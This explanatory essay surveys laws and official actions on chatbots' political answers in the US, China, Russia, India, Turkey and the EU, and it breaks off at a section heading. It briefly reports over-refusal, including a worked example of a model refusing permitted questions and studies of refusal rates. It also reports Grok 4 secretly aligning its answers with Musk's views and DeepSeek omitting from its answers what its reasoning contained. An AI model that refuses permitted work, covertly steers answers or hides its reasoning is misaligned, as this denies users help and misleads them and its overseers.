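On 9 July 2025, two weeks before Trump signed the order on "woke AI", Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. An advocacy group had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) complained that three of the chatbots, including Microsoft's Copilot, had put Trump last. But his press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, named the three as ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini. If the press release is right, Bailey was asking Microsoft to explain an answer that Copilot had not given.

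Bailey relied on a Missouri law against false advertising and other deceptive sales practices. He argued that the companies present their chatbots as finding facts without bias, so a biased answer makes that claim false. As evidence of bias, he pointed out that Trump had moved the American embassy to Jerusalem and has Jewish family members. Both facts are true, but a ranking of presidents depends on how much weight each fact deserves, and a court could hardly declare one ranking correct.

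He also warned that the companies might lose the legal "safe harbor" for "neutral publishers" because of biased answers. He apparently meant Section 230, a federal statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Section 230 does not require neutrality, and it may not cover text that a company's own model generates.

Bailey asked for "voluntary compliance" with four requests, including one for all documents on why the chatbot had ranked Trump unfavourably. He also asked whether the company's algorithms had a "disparate effect" on anyone because of their politics. That standard covers unintended effects as well as intended ones. The Trump administration later attacked Colorado for applying a similar standard to race and sex.

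None of the companies answered in public, and Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment or did not respond. Two First Amendment scholars told the newsletter that the companies had a strong legal position, but one of them, Evelyn Douek of Stanford, said this matters little if companies would rather appease officials than resist them. Platformer also noted that Bailey had not written to xAI, whose chatbot Grok had praised Hitler the day before the date on his letter. Bailey has since left office, according to *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* by the free-speech group FIRE. Missouri does not appear to have sued anyone over the ranking.

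Other attorneys general have mostly pressed AI companies about physical and psychological harm. In August 2025 the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) sent the companies a bipartisan letter from 44 of its members about children's safety. Florida's attorney general opened an investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 over harm to children and a mass shooting (Fabbro, 2026). A court can decide whether a chatbot contributed to an injury without deciding which political opinions are correct.

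### Texas drops its viewpoint rule

Texas came closer than Missouri to a law on political bias. An early version of its AI act, House Bill 149, would have banned building or deploying AI systems to discriminate intentionally by political viewpoint. It would also have stopped online services from using AI to block or demote users for their political opinions. Legislators removed both provisions before Governor Greg Abbott signed the act in June 2025.

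The final Texas act, in force since 1 January 2026, contains two narrower bans. A company may not build or deploy an AI system with the sole intent of impairing someone's constitutional rights, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. The first ban has little bearing on a politically slanted chatbot, because the constitutional right to free speech restrains governments, not private companies. The second has little bearing either, because the protected classes include race, sex and religion, but not political opinion.

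The act also provides that a disparate impact, meaning a worse result for one group, does not by itself prove intent. Colorado took the opposite approach in a 2024 law that made companies responsible for some unintended effects. That law became the main target of the federal campaign.

### The theory of "truthful outputs"

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), on 11 December 2025, the same day that OMB told agencies how to apply the purchasing order. He objected that states were making companies "embed ideological bias within models". He gave Colorado's law as an example, writing that it might force models "to produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups.

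An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump's order gave federal agencies several ways to pressure states. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), it required the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones, including any that require models to alter "truthful outputs". The order also put some states' federal broadband money at risk. *The Federal Regulatory Landscape for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Colorado General Assembly staff, reports that experts at a national briefing for state legislators thought the order would create administrative obstacles for states but would probably face challenges in court.

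Trump gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. The law firm ZwillGen called this a notable reversal, because the FTC had earlier treated biased algorithms as a legal risk for companies.

The FTC (2026) published a proposed policy statement on 1 July, more than three months late, after a 2–0 vote. Its reasoning has four steps:

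1. Companies market AI systems as giving the best answers they reasonably can, so users expect accuracy.
2. A company that secretly steers answers towards another goal deceives those users, which federal law forbids.
3. Steering is still deceptive if a state law requires it.
4. A state law that requires companies to deceive people conflicts with federal law, and federal law prevails.

The second step would extend something like the purchasing order's ban on hidden partisan judgements to every AI company with American customers. Mondaq's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy And Preemption Of State AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warned that businesses that fine-tune or deploy someone else's model could also face an inquiry. False statements that models produce through technical limitations would not count, because the FTC distinguishes them from deliberate steering. A slant that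 a model picked up from its training text would presumably not count either.

The theory covers more than progressive steering. According to Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC lists a developer's own policy preferences among the possible motives. In July 2025, Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions to match its answers to them. The theory would seem to cover a company that designed its chatbot to do this without telling users. The FTC's own example, however, is a developer who distorts facts to correct "historical injustices".

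The first step is plausible for a tax calculation but less so for politics. As evidence of trust, the FTC cites one developer's finding that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. This shows that people rely on chatbots, but not what they expect when they ask about abortion. Many might expect a balanced answer or a polite refusal.

The last step has a bigger problem, because the FTC accepts that a company can avoid deceiving people by telling them what it is doing. A company could therefore obey both governments by adjusting its model as the state requires and telling its users. The FTC tries to make this difficult. *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the disclosure must "clearly and conspicuously dispel" the idea that the system aims for the best possible answer, and that fine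 print is not enough. Few companies would want to tell customers that, but they could, so the two laws do not contradict each other.

The same passage means a federal vendor might satisfy the purchasing order's disclosure exception by publishing its system prompt but still be deceiving the public under the FTC's stricter test.

A group of State Attorneys General (2026) told the FTC that its premise was wrong. They agreed that people value accurate answers but argued that AI models "are not inherently unbiased", so removing unlawful bias improves a model's answers rather than distorting them. Their argument fits what researchers know about training, which does not guarantee that a model's first answer is truthful.

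### Is an anti-discrimination rule an ideological mandate?

Colorado's original act, Senate Bill 24-205, covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" and had to tell the public and the state how they managed the risk. The state could seek $20,000 for each violation.

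xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the act took effect. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company argued that Colorado was trying to "embed the State's preferred views" in AI systems, above all on racial justice. Grok counted as high-risk, xAI argued, because employers can use it to screen CVs and mortgage brokers can use it to process applications. To comply, xAI would have to change what Grok writes, which it considers compelled speech. It also argued that the act was too vague, reached far beyond Colorado's borders and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

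The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. It argued that a company can prevent unequal outcomes between groups only by treating people differently because of their race or sex, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes In Case Seeking To Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the department's civil rights division, said that Colorado was making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", according to CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*.

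This argument works for some systems but not others. Suppose a lender uses a model to estimate each applicant's chance of failing to repay, and refuses anyone above 15%. If members of one group have lower incomes on average, the lender may refuse a larger share of them even though the model's estimates are accurate. A lender that wanted equal approval rates could lower the reported risk of an applicant in that group from 18% to 14%. That would be a false result of the kind Trump described, and it would treat applicants from different groups differently even if their finances were the same.

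But a developer can often narrow a gap without falsifying anything. It might remove a piece of data, such as how long someone has lived at an address, if that data barely improves the estimates but excludes many more people from one group. In other cases, such as the hospital algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness, one correction reduces both the disparity and the error.

"Truthful" is also an odd word for many of the outputs that Colorado regulated, because they are decisions. An estimate that an applicant has an 18% chance of default may be accurate, but the decision to reject the applicant also depends on the lender's choice of a 15% limit. A state can restrict how lenders choose such limits without changing any fact.

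Colorado's law also defined algorithmic discrimination more narrowly than its opponents suggested. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) quotes the definition as "unlawful differential treatment or impact". Trump's order quoted it without the word "unlawful". Existing civil rights law generally lets an employer keep a test that disadvantages one group if the test is necessary for the job and no fairer alternative works as well. An accurate model might therefore have been lawful even if its results were unequal.

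The act also exempted some efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI called this exemption the act's most obvious constitutional defect, but in making that charge it left out the exemption's opening words, which covered "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool". That would include advertising a job more widely but not rejecting a candidate because he is white. Still, the exemption favoured one side of a political argument, because Colorado did not similarly protect companies that widened their pools for other reasons.

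xAI's claim that Colorado was dictating Grok's opinions is harder to support. The act was about consequential decisions, and it largely exempted chatbots that only answer questions. A user who asked Grok whether affirmative action is fair would not have triggered the duty of care. However, the exemption applied only if the chatbot's usage policy banned "discriminatory or harmful" content. That condition did concern what a chatbot may write, and the act did not define "harmful". It gives xAI a better argument than the ban on algorithmic discrimination does.

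Colorado's law contained contestable values, as any anti-discrimination law does, but it mostly regulated how companies treated people rather than what their models said about politics. By contrast, the federal purchasing order regulates a model's answers on race and sex but has no rule about whom an agency's model may deny a benefit.

### Colorado's answer and the replacement law

Colorado has not yet had to defend the act in court. Its attorney general, Phil Weiser, declined to comment when the Justice Department joined the case. The same day, he, xAI and the department jointly asked the court to pause the case. StateScoop (2026) quoted their motion, in which Weiser promised not to enforce the act or any replacement until he had finished writing the rules for it.

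Senator Robert Rodriguez, who wrote the act, argued in 2024 that many algorithms have "biases baked in" that can lead to discrimination in hiring and housing, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026). The Center for Democracy & Technology criticised the pause as another delay in protecting people from documented harms.

Weiser was in an awkward position because he had called the law "really problematic" in 2025. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with "reservations". xAI quoted both men at length, but the quoted remarks were about the burden on business and the risk of driving companies away, and neither man conceded that the law imposed an ideology.

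On 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the pause. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that companies will face no penalties for anything they do up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado finishes its rules to make that request.

In May the legislature passed Senate Bill 26-189, a narrower act on automated decisions that repeals and replaces the original (Proskauer, *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*, 2026). The original never took effect. Federal officials still kept using Colorado as their main example, as Sequeira pointed out in July in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). The FTC's proposal refers to the "recently revised" act, but the claim that Colorado forces models to produce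 false results dates from the earlier version.

The replacement act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Weiser scheduled a hearing on its rules for 26 October 2026, and enforcement was still suspended that month (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). If xAI continues its case, it will have to show that the new act has the same faults as the old one.

### Proposals for Congress

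In March 2026 the Trump administration sent Congress its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which recommended a federal law that would override state AI laws imposing "undue burdens" and bar states from regulating AI development. States would keep control over their own AI purchases, so a state could still require the chatbots its agencies buy to be politically neutral.

The framework also recommended that Congress stop the federal government from coercing AI providers to "ban, compel, or alter content based on partisan or ideological agendas". Congress would also give Americans a way to seek redress if a federal agency tried to dictate what an AI platform tells them. This would be a change, because nobody can enforce the purchasing order's promise of neutrality in court.

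Trump's officials could argue that the purchasing order fits this principle because a customer who declines to buy a product isn't coercing the seller. The FTC's proposal is harder to reconcile with the principle because an investigation can lead to penalties or years of supervision, which would give a company investigated for "ideological" steering a strong incentive to change its model's answers. The recommendation covers only the federal government, so it would not restrain a state official like Bailey.

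The same month, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a much more interventionist draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It would require outside audits of high-risk AI systems, including those of companies that sell nothing to the government, for discrimination based on viewpoint or political affiliation. The auditors would have to choose among the conflicting measures of political bias.

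House Republicans have also used Congress's power to investigate. In March 2025, Representative Jim Jordan demanded records from 16 technology companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor lawful speech in their AI products, as Platformer recounts. Four months later, Bailey made nearly the opposite complaint, that companies had not restrained their chatbots enough.

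### What binds anyone in December 2026

| Measure | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| **Missouri's letters** | Requests for voluntary answers | Nobody |
| **Texas's AI act** | In force since January 2026 | Companies that build or deploy AI in Texas, but without a rule on political viewpoint |
| **Executive Order 14365** | In force | Federal agencies, not states or companies |
| **FTC policy statement** | Still a proposal at the end of August 2026 | Nobody; even a final version would only explain how the FTC reads existing law |
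| **Colorado's replacement act** | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with enforcement suspended | Nobody yet |
| **March 2026 framework and Blackburn's draft** | Proposals that Congress has not enacted | Nobody |

None of these measures currently requires a private company to make its public chatbot politically neutral. But existing bans on deceptive practices apply to companies, and the FTC or a state could try to apply them to a chatbot's politics without a new law. A developer that advertises its model as "unbiased" takes a larger legal risk than one that doesn't.

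Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. A bill to override state AI laws or require viewpoint audits will then need Democratic support, so Blackburn's approach is unlikely to pass. Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena officials and companies about political pressure on AI models, as Jordan did as a Republican chair. But Democrats cannot repeal Trump's orders by themselves, because he can veto their bills and overriding a veto requires two thirds of each house. The Justice Department can also continue its case against Colorado, where a new governor and attorney general will take over in January because of term limits.

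## Official values for AI in China, Russia, India and Europe

China, unlike the United States, requires companies to make their public chatbots follow official values and to satisfy the regulator before launch. The Chinese system also includes a published test with pass marks, which Trump's order lacks. Russia, India, Turkey and the European Union have also taken political or civic measures on AI, but most are much less specific.

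### China's duty and the filing system

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued its Interim Measures on generative AI in July 2023, and they took effect that August. Article 4, in the translation published as Sidley's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires providers and users to "adhere to the core socialist values". These are twelve terms that the Communist Party adopted in 2012, including prosperity, democracy, freedom, patriotism and friendship. They are as hard for an engineer to apply as the word "neutral". But Article 4 also prohibits AI from producing certain content, such as content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity.

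The final version was milder than the draft of April 2023. The Decoder reported that the draft included fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and would have required a government review of every model. The CAC dropped the fines, limited the review to services for the public, and asked companies to take effective measures rather than guarantee results. A firm that uses a model only for its own staff therefore does not have to file.

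Article 17 requires providers to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC before releasing any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which presumably includes any popular chatbot. Pan and Xu report in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that 238 services completed this licensing process in 2024. The Measures leave penalties to other laws, under which the CAC can fine a company or shut it down.

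The CAC also checks on companies afterwards and has audited their models, with particular attention to how they answer politically sensitive questions. During a campaign between April and July 2025, the CAC reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic material.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says in Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It's also keeping it in line* that China's testing requirements initially delayed some launches and pushed some companies out of generative AI. He does not think the requirements have stopped China from competing, and the strength of its recent models supports his view.

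### How a value becomes a pass rate

In February 2024, the standards committee TC260 turned Article 4 into a checklist. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists what companies should assess before they file. The successor, a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China titled *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has been in force since 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft both documents, and DeepSeek helped with the later one.

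Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight count as violations of core socialist values:

- inciting subversion of the state or the overthrow of the socialist system
- endangering national security or harming the national image
- inciting separatism or undermining unity and stability
- promoting terrorism or extremism
- promoting ethnic hatred
- promoting violence, obscenity or pornography
- spreading false and harmful information
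- anything else that Chinese law prohibits

Another nine concern discrimination, including by ethnicity, belief, gender and age. The remaining 14 range from copyright infringement to unreliable medical information.

The test therefore defines the official values by what violates them, and a model can pass without praising the Party. In its 2024 document, TC260 told companies to guide their models towards "positive" content in all conversations, but the model safety section of the 2025 standard leaves this out.

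A company has to build most of the test itself. It compiles a list of sensitive keywords and three banks of questions, one that might provoke risky answers, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. The last bank covers China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a company cannot pass simply by making its model refuse all political questions.

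| | 2024 document | 2025 national standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Keywords** | At least 10,000, updated weekly | The same |
| **Questions that might provoke risky answers** | At least 2,000, updated monthly | The same |
| **Questions to refuse, and questions to answer** | At least 500 of each | The same |
| **Answers free of all 31 risks** | At least 90% in each of three checks: by people, by keywords and by a classification model | At least 90% in each of two checks: by people and by software |
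| **Refusals of questions the model should refuse** | At least 95% | The same, but in an annex of reference methods |
| **Refusals of questions the model should answer** | At most 5% | The same, but in an annex of reference methods |
| **Users who enter banned material** | Measures such as suspension after three consecutive entries or five in a day | The provider sets and announces its own limit |

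In China, companies must filter data before training a model on it. They may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". People must then check at least 4,000 items of the training data and find at least 96% of them clean. TC260's 2024 document also barred any information that China blocks under its internet rules, but the 2025 standard's section on data sources has no such clause.

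Both documents also call for accurate answers, but they tie accuracy to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". Trump's order calls for historical accuracy and for models to acknowledge uncertainty. The difference matters far more for a question about the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989 than for one about chemistry, because decades of censorship have shaped what the Chinese mainstream perceives.

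### A model that fails twice and then passes

When a company tests a new chatbot, the smallest samples the 2025 standard allows are 1,000 questions for each check of its answers and 300 from each refusal bank.

| Check | Pass mark | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean answers, checked by people** | 900 of 1,000 | 962 | 921 | 938 |
| **Clean answers, checked by software** | 900 of 1,000 | 970 | 930 | 945 |
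| **Refusals where it should refuse** | At least 285 of 300 | 294 | 279 | 288 |
| **Refusals where it should answer** | At most 15 of 300 | 27 | 9 | 14 |
| **Result** | | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The first version is too cautious and refuses 9% of the questions it should answer, perhaps because a keyword filter blocks every mention of Tibet, even in questions about geography. The company loosens the filter, and the second version refuses only 93% of the questions it should refuse. The third version meets both pass marks. A model must meet every pass mark, so a very high score for clean answers cannot make up for needless refusals.

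A model could meet these pass marks even if it failed every question on subversion. Only 50 of the 2,000 provocative questions have to concern subversion, so a random sample of 1,000 might contain about 25. A model could answer all 25 unacceptably and still pass if it did well on the rest. Similarly, a sample of 300 questions that a model should refuse might contain only 12 on subversion. A model that answered those 12 and refused the others would have a refusal rate of 96%.

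It would be unwise for a company to rely on this, because the CAC runs its own audits. TC260 also published an emergency guide in September 2025. According to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a provider must immediately report serious violations of core socialist values to the authorities if they occur five times within 24 hours, affect more than 10,000 users or might have a harmful social influence. A company could therefore pass the test with a 10% failure rate and still have to report five serious violations in a day.

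The 2024 document let a company assess itself or hire an outside assessor, but at least three responsible managers had to sign the report. A company that missed a requirement could say so and submit a plan for meeting it. Georgetown University's translators of the 2025 standard doubt that China can enforce the standard's stricter provisions while Chinese developers are competing so fiercely and releasing models so quickly.

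### The rules of 2026

China still has no dedicated national AI law, as Greenberg Traurig's *China Newsletter* (2026) noted on 4 December. Instead, it has added AI provisions to older laws and issued rules for particular products.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) reports that a new article on AI affirms state support for developing the technology. The amended law also raises fines for companies that fail to remove illegal content, according to Latham & Watkins' *China's Cybersecurity Law Amendments Increase Penalties, Broaden Extraterritorial Enforcement* (2026). Because the Interim Measures take their penalties partly from this law, violating them can now lead to higher fines.

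The CAC and four other departments issued rules on human-like chatbots, such as virtual companions, on 10 April, and the rules took effect on 15 July. Picozza (2026), in *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI*, described an earlier draft that repeated the duty to uphold core socialist values and would have required a security assessment at launch and again when a service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) emphasised the final rules' bans on encouraging self-harm, emotional dependency and manipulation, which are also concerns in many democracies.

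In September the CAC published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that the framework extends oversight to AI agents and open-source models. The CAC's sanctions this year include action against the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking the rules on labelling AI-generated content, not for their politics.

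### What Chinese models refuse to answer

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events censored on social media. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the foreign models refused more than 2.8% of the time.

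Some answers were worse than refusals, because a user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist. An answer about internet censorship left out the Great Firewall and said that the government manages the internet according to law.

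Chinese training text explains part of this, because censorship has removed mentions of many events from it. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but that gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. The Chinese models also refused far less often on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four, was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect. This is consistent with the rules causing the refusals, but ChatGLM also had academic origins, and Pan and Xu say their study cannot establish the cause. Most of the models they tested date from 2023, so the exact percentages are out of date.

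Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models with a better experimental design. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. When asked in English, four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, gave a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city but referred a user in a Chinese city to official channels.

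The researchers also varied whether a request expressed an opinion or organised other people, and whether it supported or opposed the government.

| Request | Refusals by the Chinese models |
|---|---|
| **Express support for the government** | 24% |
| **Organise people in support of the government** | 54% |
| **Express opposition to the government** | 42% |
| **Organise people against the government** | 66% |

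The models refused to help organise a pro-government rally more often than they refused to help with a statement opposing the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated much criticism but removed calls to gather, and it fits the concern with "social mobilization" in the Interim Measures. But the models also refused 42% of requests for plain criticism, which goes well beyond that pattern. Three of the models, when asked to classify the same critical requests, correctly recognised 95% as not mobilising anyone, so confusion alone does not explain the refusals. Liu and colleagues suggest that a developer may block too much because letting something through is riskier.

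The models deflected in 23% of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. For example, they recommended official channels or gave heavily qualified help. An auditor who counts only refusals would miss these answers. Deflecting might also help a company stay below the Chinese standard's 5% limit on needless refusals, since the model has replied.

This experiment does not prove that Chinese law caused the pattern either. The American models also refused 23% of requests about China and none about the foreign democracy. In a broader comparison of political and other harmful requests, the difference between Chinese and American models was not statistically significant.

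How censored a model appears depends heavily on what it is asked. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek's R1 on sensitive subjects, using prompts based mostly on Reddit and Twitter posts, and found a censorship rate of 100% in 66 of 96 categories. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that only 1.9% of its topics triggered an outright block. But it also found that DeepSeek sometimes left out of its final answer what it had included in its written reasoning. This was most common on legal institutions, politics and historical events, and did not happen on technology or the environment. On a wide range of social issues, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reported refusal rates of 2.5% for DeepSeek in English and 2.7% in Chinese, between GPT-5's 1.2% and GPT-4.1's 3.9%. A buyer who tested DeepSeek only on these issues would see nothing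 unusual.

Chinese censorship may also affect models that were never filed with Chinese regulators. Fortune (2026) described a study in *Nature* that examined Chinese media material in CulturaX, a public collection of training text. Liu and colleagues cite related evidence that training on state-controlled media makes a model more favourable to the leaders and institutions those media promote. Fortune found no evidence that Beijing had deliberately manipulated American models.

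### Russia and "traditional values"

President Vladimir Putin's Decree 809 of November 2022 lists Russia's "traditional spiritual and moral values", including patriotism, service to the fatherland, the strong family and the priority of the spiritual over the material. It treats their protection as a matter of national security and names the United States among the threats to them. The decree guides officials but sets no test that a developer could run on a chatbot.

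At a Moscow conference in November 2023, Putin complained that Western search engines and generative models often ignore Russian culture or "cancel" it, and he called foreign dominance of the technology unacceptable. At the same conference two years later, he argued that Russia needs its own language models because such models influence people's values. Putin and Trump both accuse developers of building a foreign or hostile ideology into their models, but Trump's order calls for neutral models, while Putin wants models that reflect Russia's own values.

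Russian law also gives companies a more immediate reason for caution. Since 2022 it has punished "discrediting" the armed forces and banned favourable portrayals of same-sex relationships for audiences of all ages. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures and found that the two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often in Russian. However, YandexGPT also refused often in Spanish, and in some refusals across the study the model said it did not know the person. The study measured only the models' behaviour, so it cannot show which refusals the companies intended or which law, if any, they had in mind.

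### India's two advisories

In February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist, and it replied that some experts had described his policies that way. Gemini was more guarded about Donald Trump. The minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar raised a possible breach of India's IT laws, and his ministry responded with an advisory to online platforms on 1 March, weeks before a general election.

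The advisory told platforms to make sure their AI models did not permit bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of elections. It also told them to get explicit government permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable models to Indian users. Since every language model is unreliable to some extent, the advisory, read literally, would have created a licensing system like China's, but without a test or an application procedure. Entrepreneurs protested, and Chandrasekhar said the permission requirement was meant for large platforms, not start-ups.

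On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory and dropped the permission requirement. It kept the language on bias and elections and still asked platforms to label unreliable models. Neither version defined bias. An advisory is not a statute, and lawyers questioned whether the ministry had the power to require prior permission. Companies could still fear ignoring the advisory, because a platform that neglects its duties under India's IT rules can lose its protection from liability for what users post. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 relied mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures.

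### Turkey's action against Grok

On 9 July 2025 a court in Ankara ordered a block on some of Grok's posts on X, about 50 according to the Turkish law professor Yaman Akdeniz. Prosecutors had opened an investigation into replies that insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values. Grok also praised Hitler that same week.

Turkey acted under general laws rather than an AI law. Insulting the president is a crime that carries up to four years in prison, and courts can order internet posts blocked. The order was narrow, since Grok stayed available and the court did not tell xAI how to train it. But a developer that wants to avoid more such orders could simply make its model more polite about Erdoğan than about his opponents, which would give the model a political slant that the law does not require.

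### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes no general duty of political neutrality. Its main rules on bias apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Developers of these systems must examine the training data for biases that could harm people's safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. These rules are much closer to Colorado's original act than to Trump's order.

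The Act also classes a system as high-risk if its purpose is to influence an election or how people vote. This would include a tool that writes personalised messages to persuade voters, but normally not a general chatbot that explains party manifestos. According to Mills, in July 2026 the EU postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, while the Act's transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026.

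Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act's preamble lists harm to democratic processes as one of these risks, and under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers should study whether their models could manipulate people on a large scale. An extremely persuasive model would be a concern whichever party it helped.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, comes closer to regulating political content. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce any negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes". These include X, which has Grok built in. The law does not define a negative effect on civic discourse, so a chatbot that consistently favoured the Greens would be much harder to judge than one that gave voters the wrong polling date. The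 decision would fall to the European Commission, which enforces these duties and is itself a political body.

Platforms must also act on illegal content, and some countries outlaw particular opinions. Germany and France ban Holocaust denial, and in November 2025 Paris prosecutors added Grok's French-language posts about the gas chambers at Auschwitz to an existing investigation of X. A law against denying a well-documented genocide is compatible with truth-seeking, but it singles out one viewpoint.

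As a whole, the European rules do not prescribe a viewpoint for chatbots. They name values such as democracy and fundamental rights but do not require a model to endorse them or forbid it to criticise the EU. The best counterargument, which many American Republicans make, is that "civic discourse" is vague and the fines are large, so a cautious platform might suppress lawful opinions. That is a fair warning about how the Commission could use the law, but the text itself favours no party or doctrine.

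### How the regimes compare

China and the United States both demand documents on how companies train and test their models, and both leave officials to interpret a political term. China's rules apply to public chatbots, not just to those the government buys. They also openly protect a particular ideology, while Trump's order forbids developers to favour one secretly. China's standard treats discrimination by ethnicity or gender as a fault in an answer, whereas Trump's order gives DEI as its example of dogma.

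The Chinese and American tests are also nearly opposites. China publishes the pass marks and lets companies write the questions, while the US General Services Administration can keep its own questions secret and has set no pass mark.

| Regime | Who must comply | Named value | How officials test it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | Providers of generative AI to the public | Core socialist values | Company tests with published pass marks, then filing and audits by the CAC | No lawful public launch; fines or closure under other laws |
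| **Russia** | State bodies, under Decree 809; companies, under general speech laws | Traditional spiritual and moral values | No test in the decree | None in the decree; fines or prison under the speech laws |
| **India** | Online platforms that offer AI | No bias or discrimination, and electoral integrity | No test in either advisory | Possible loss of protection from liability for users' posts |
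| **Turkey** | Anyone who publishes in Turkey | Respect for the president, Atatürk and religion | Prosecutors and courts judge individual posts | Blocked posts; up to four years in prison for insulting the president |
| **European Union** | Developers and users of high-risk AI, developers of the most powerful models, and very large platforms | Fundamental rights, democracy and civic discourse | Companies assess their own risks, and regulators review them | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for most AI Act breaches; up to 6% of turnover for platforms |
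| **United States, Executive Order 14319** | Federal agencies, and vendors through their contracts | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | Vendors' documents and any tests an agency chooses, with no common pass mark | Loss of the contract and possible decommissioning costs |

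## What United States law allows the government to demand

The First Amendment would almost certainly stop a United States regulator from keeping a chatbot off the public market because of its political answers, as China's regulator can. But the government also buys software, and any buyer has to prefer some products to others. An agency that rejects a chatbot for giving partisan answers to benefit claimants is hardly censoring anyone. It comes much closer to censorship if it makes the company change the version everyone else uses, or bans the company because its chief executive criticised the president.

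No court appears to have ruled on the Unbiased AI Principles, so the limits have to come from older cases about clinics, charities, rubbish collectors and insurers. How much those cases restrict a neutrality rule depends largely on whether the rule covers only the model a vendor delivers to the government or also requires the vendor to keep its public chatbot neutral. Trump's order, on its face, covers only the delivered model.

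### What the Supreme Court has allowed and forbidden

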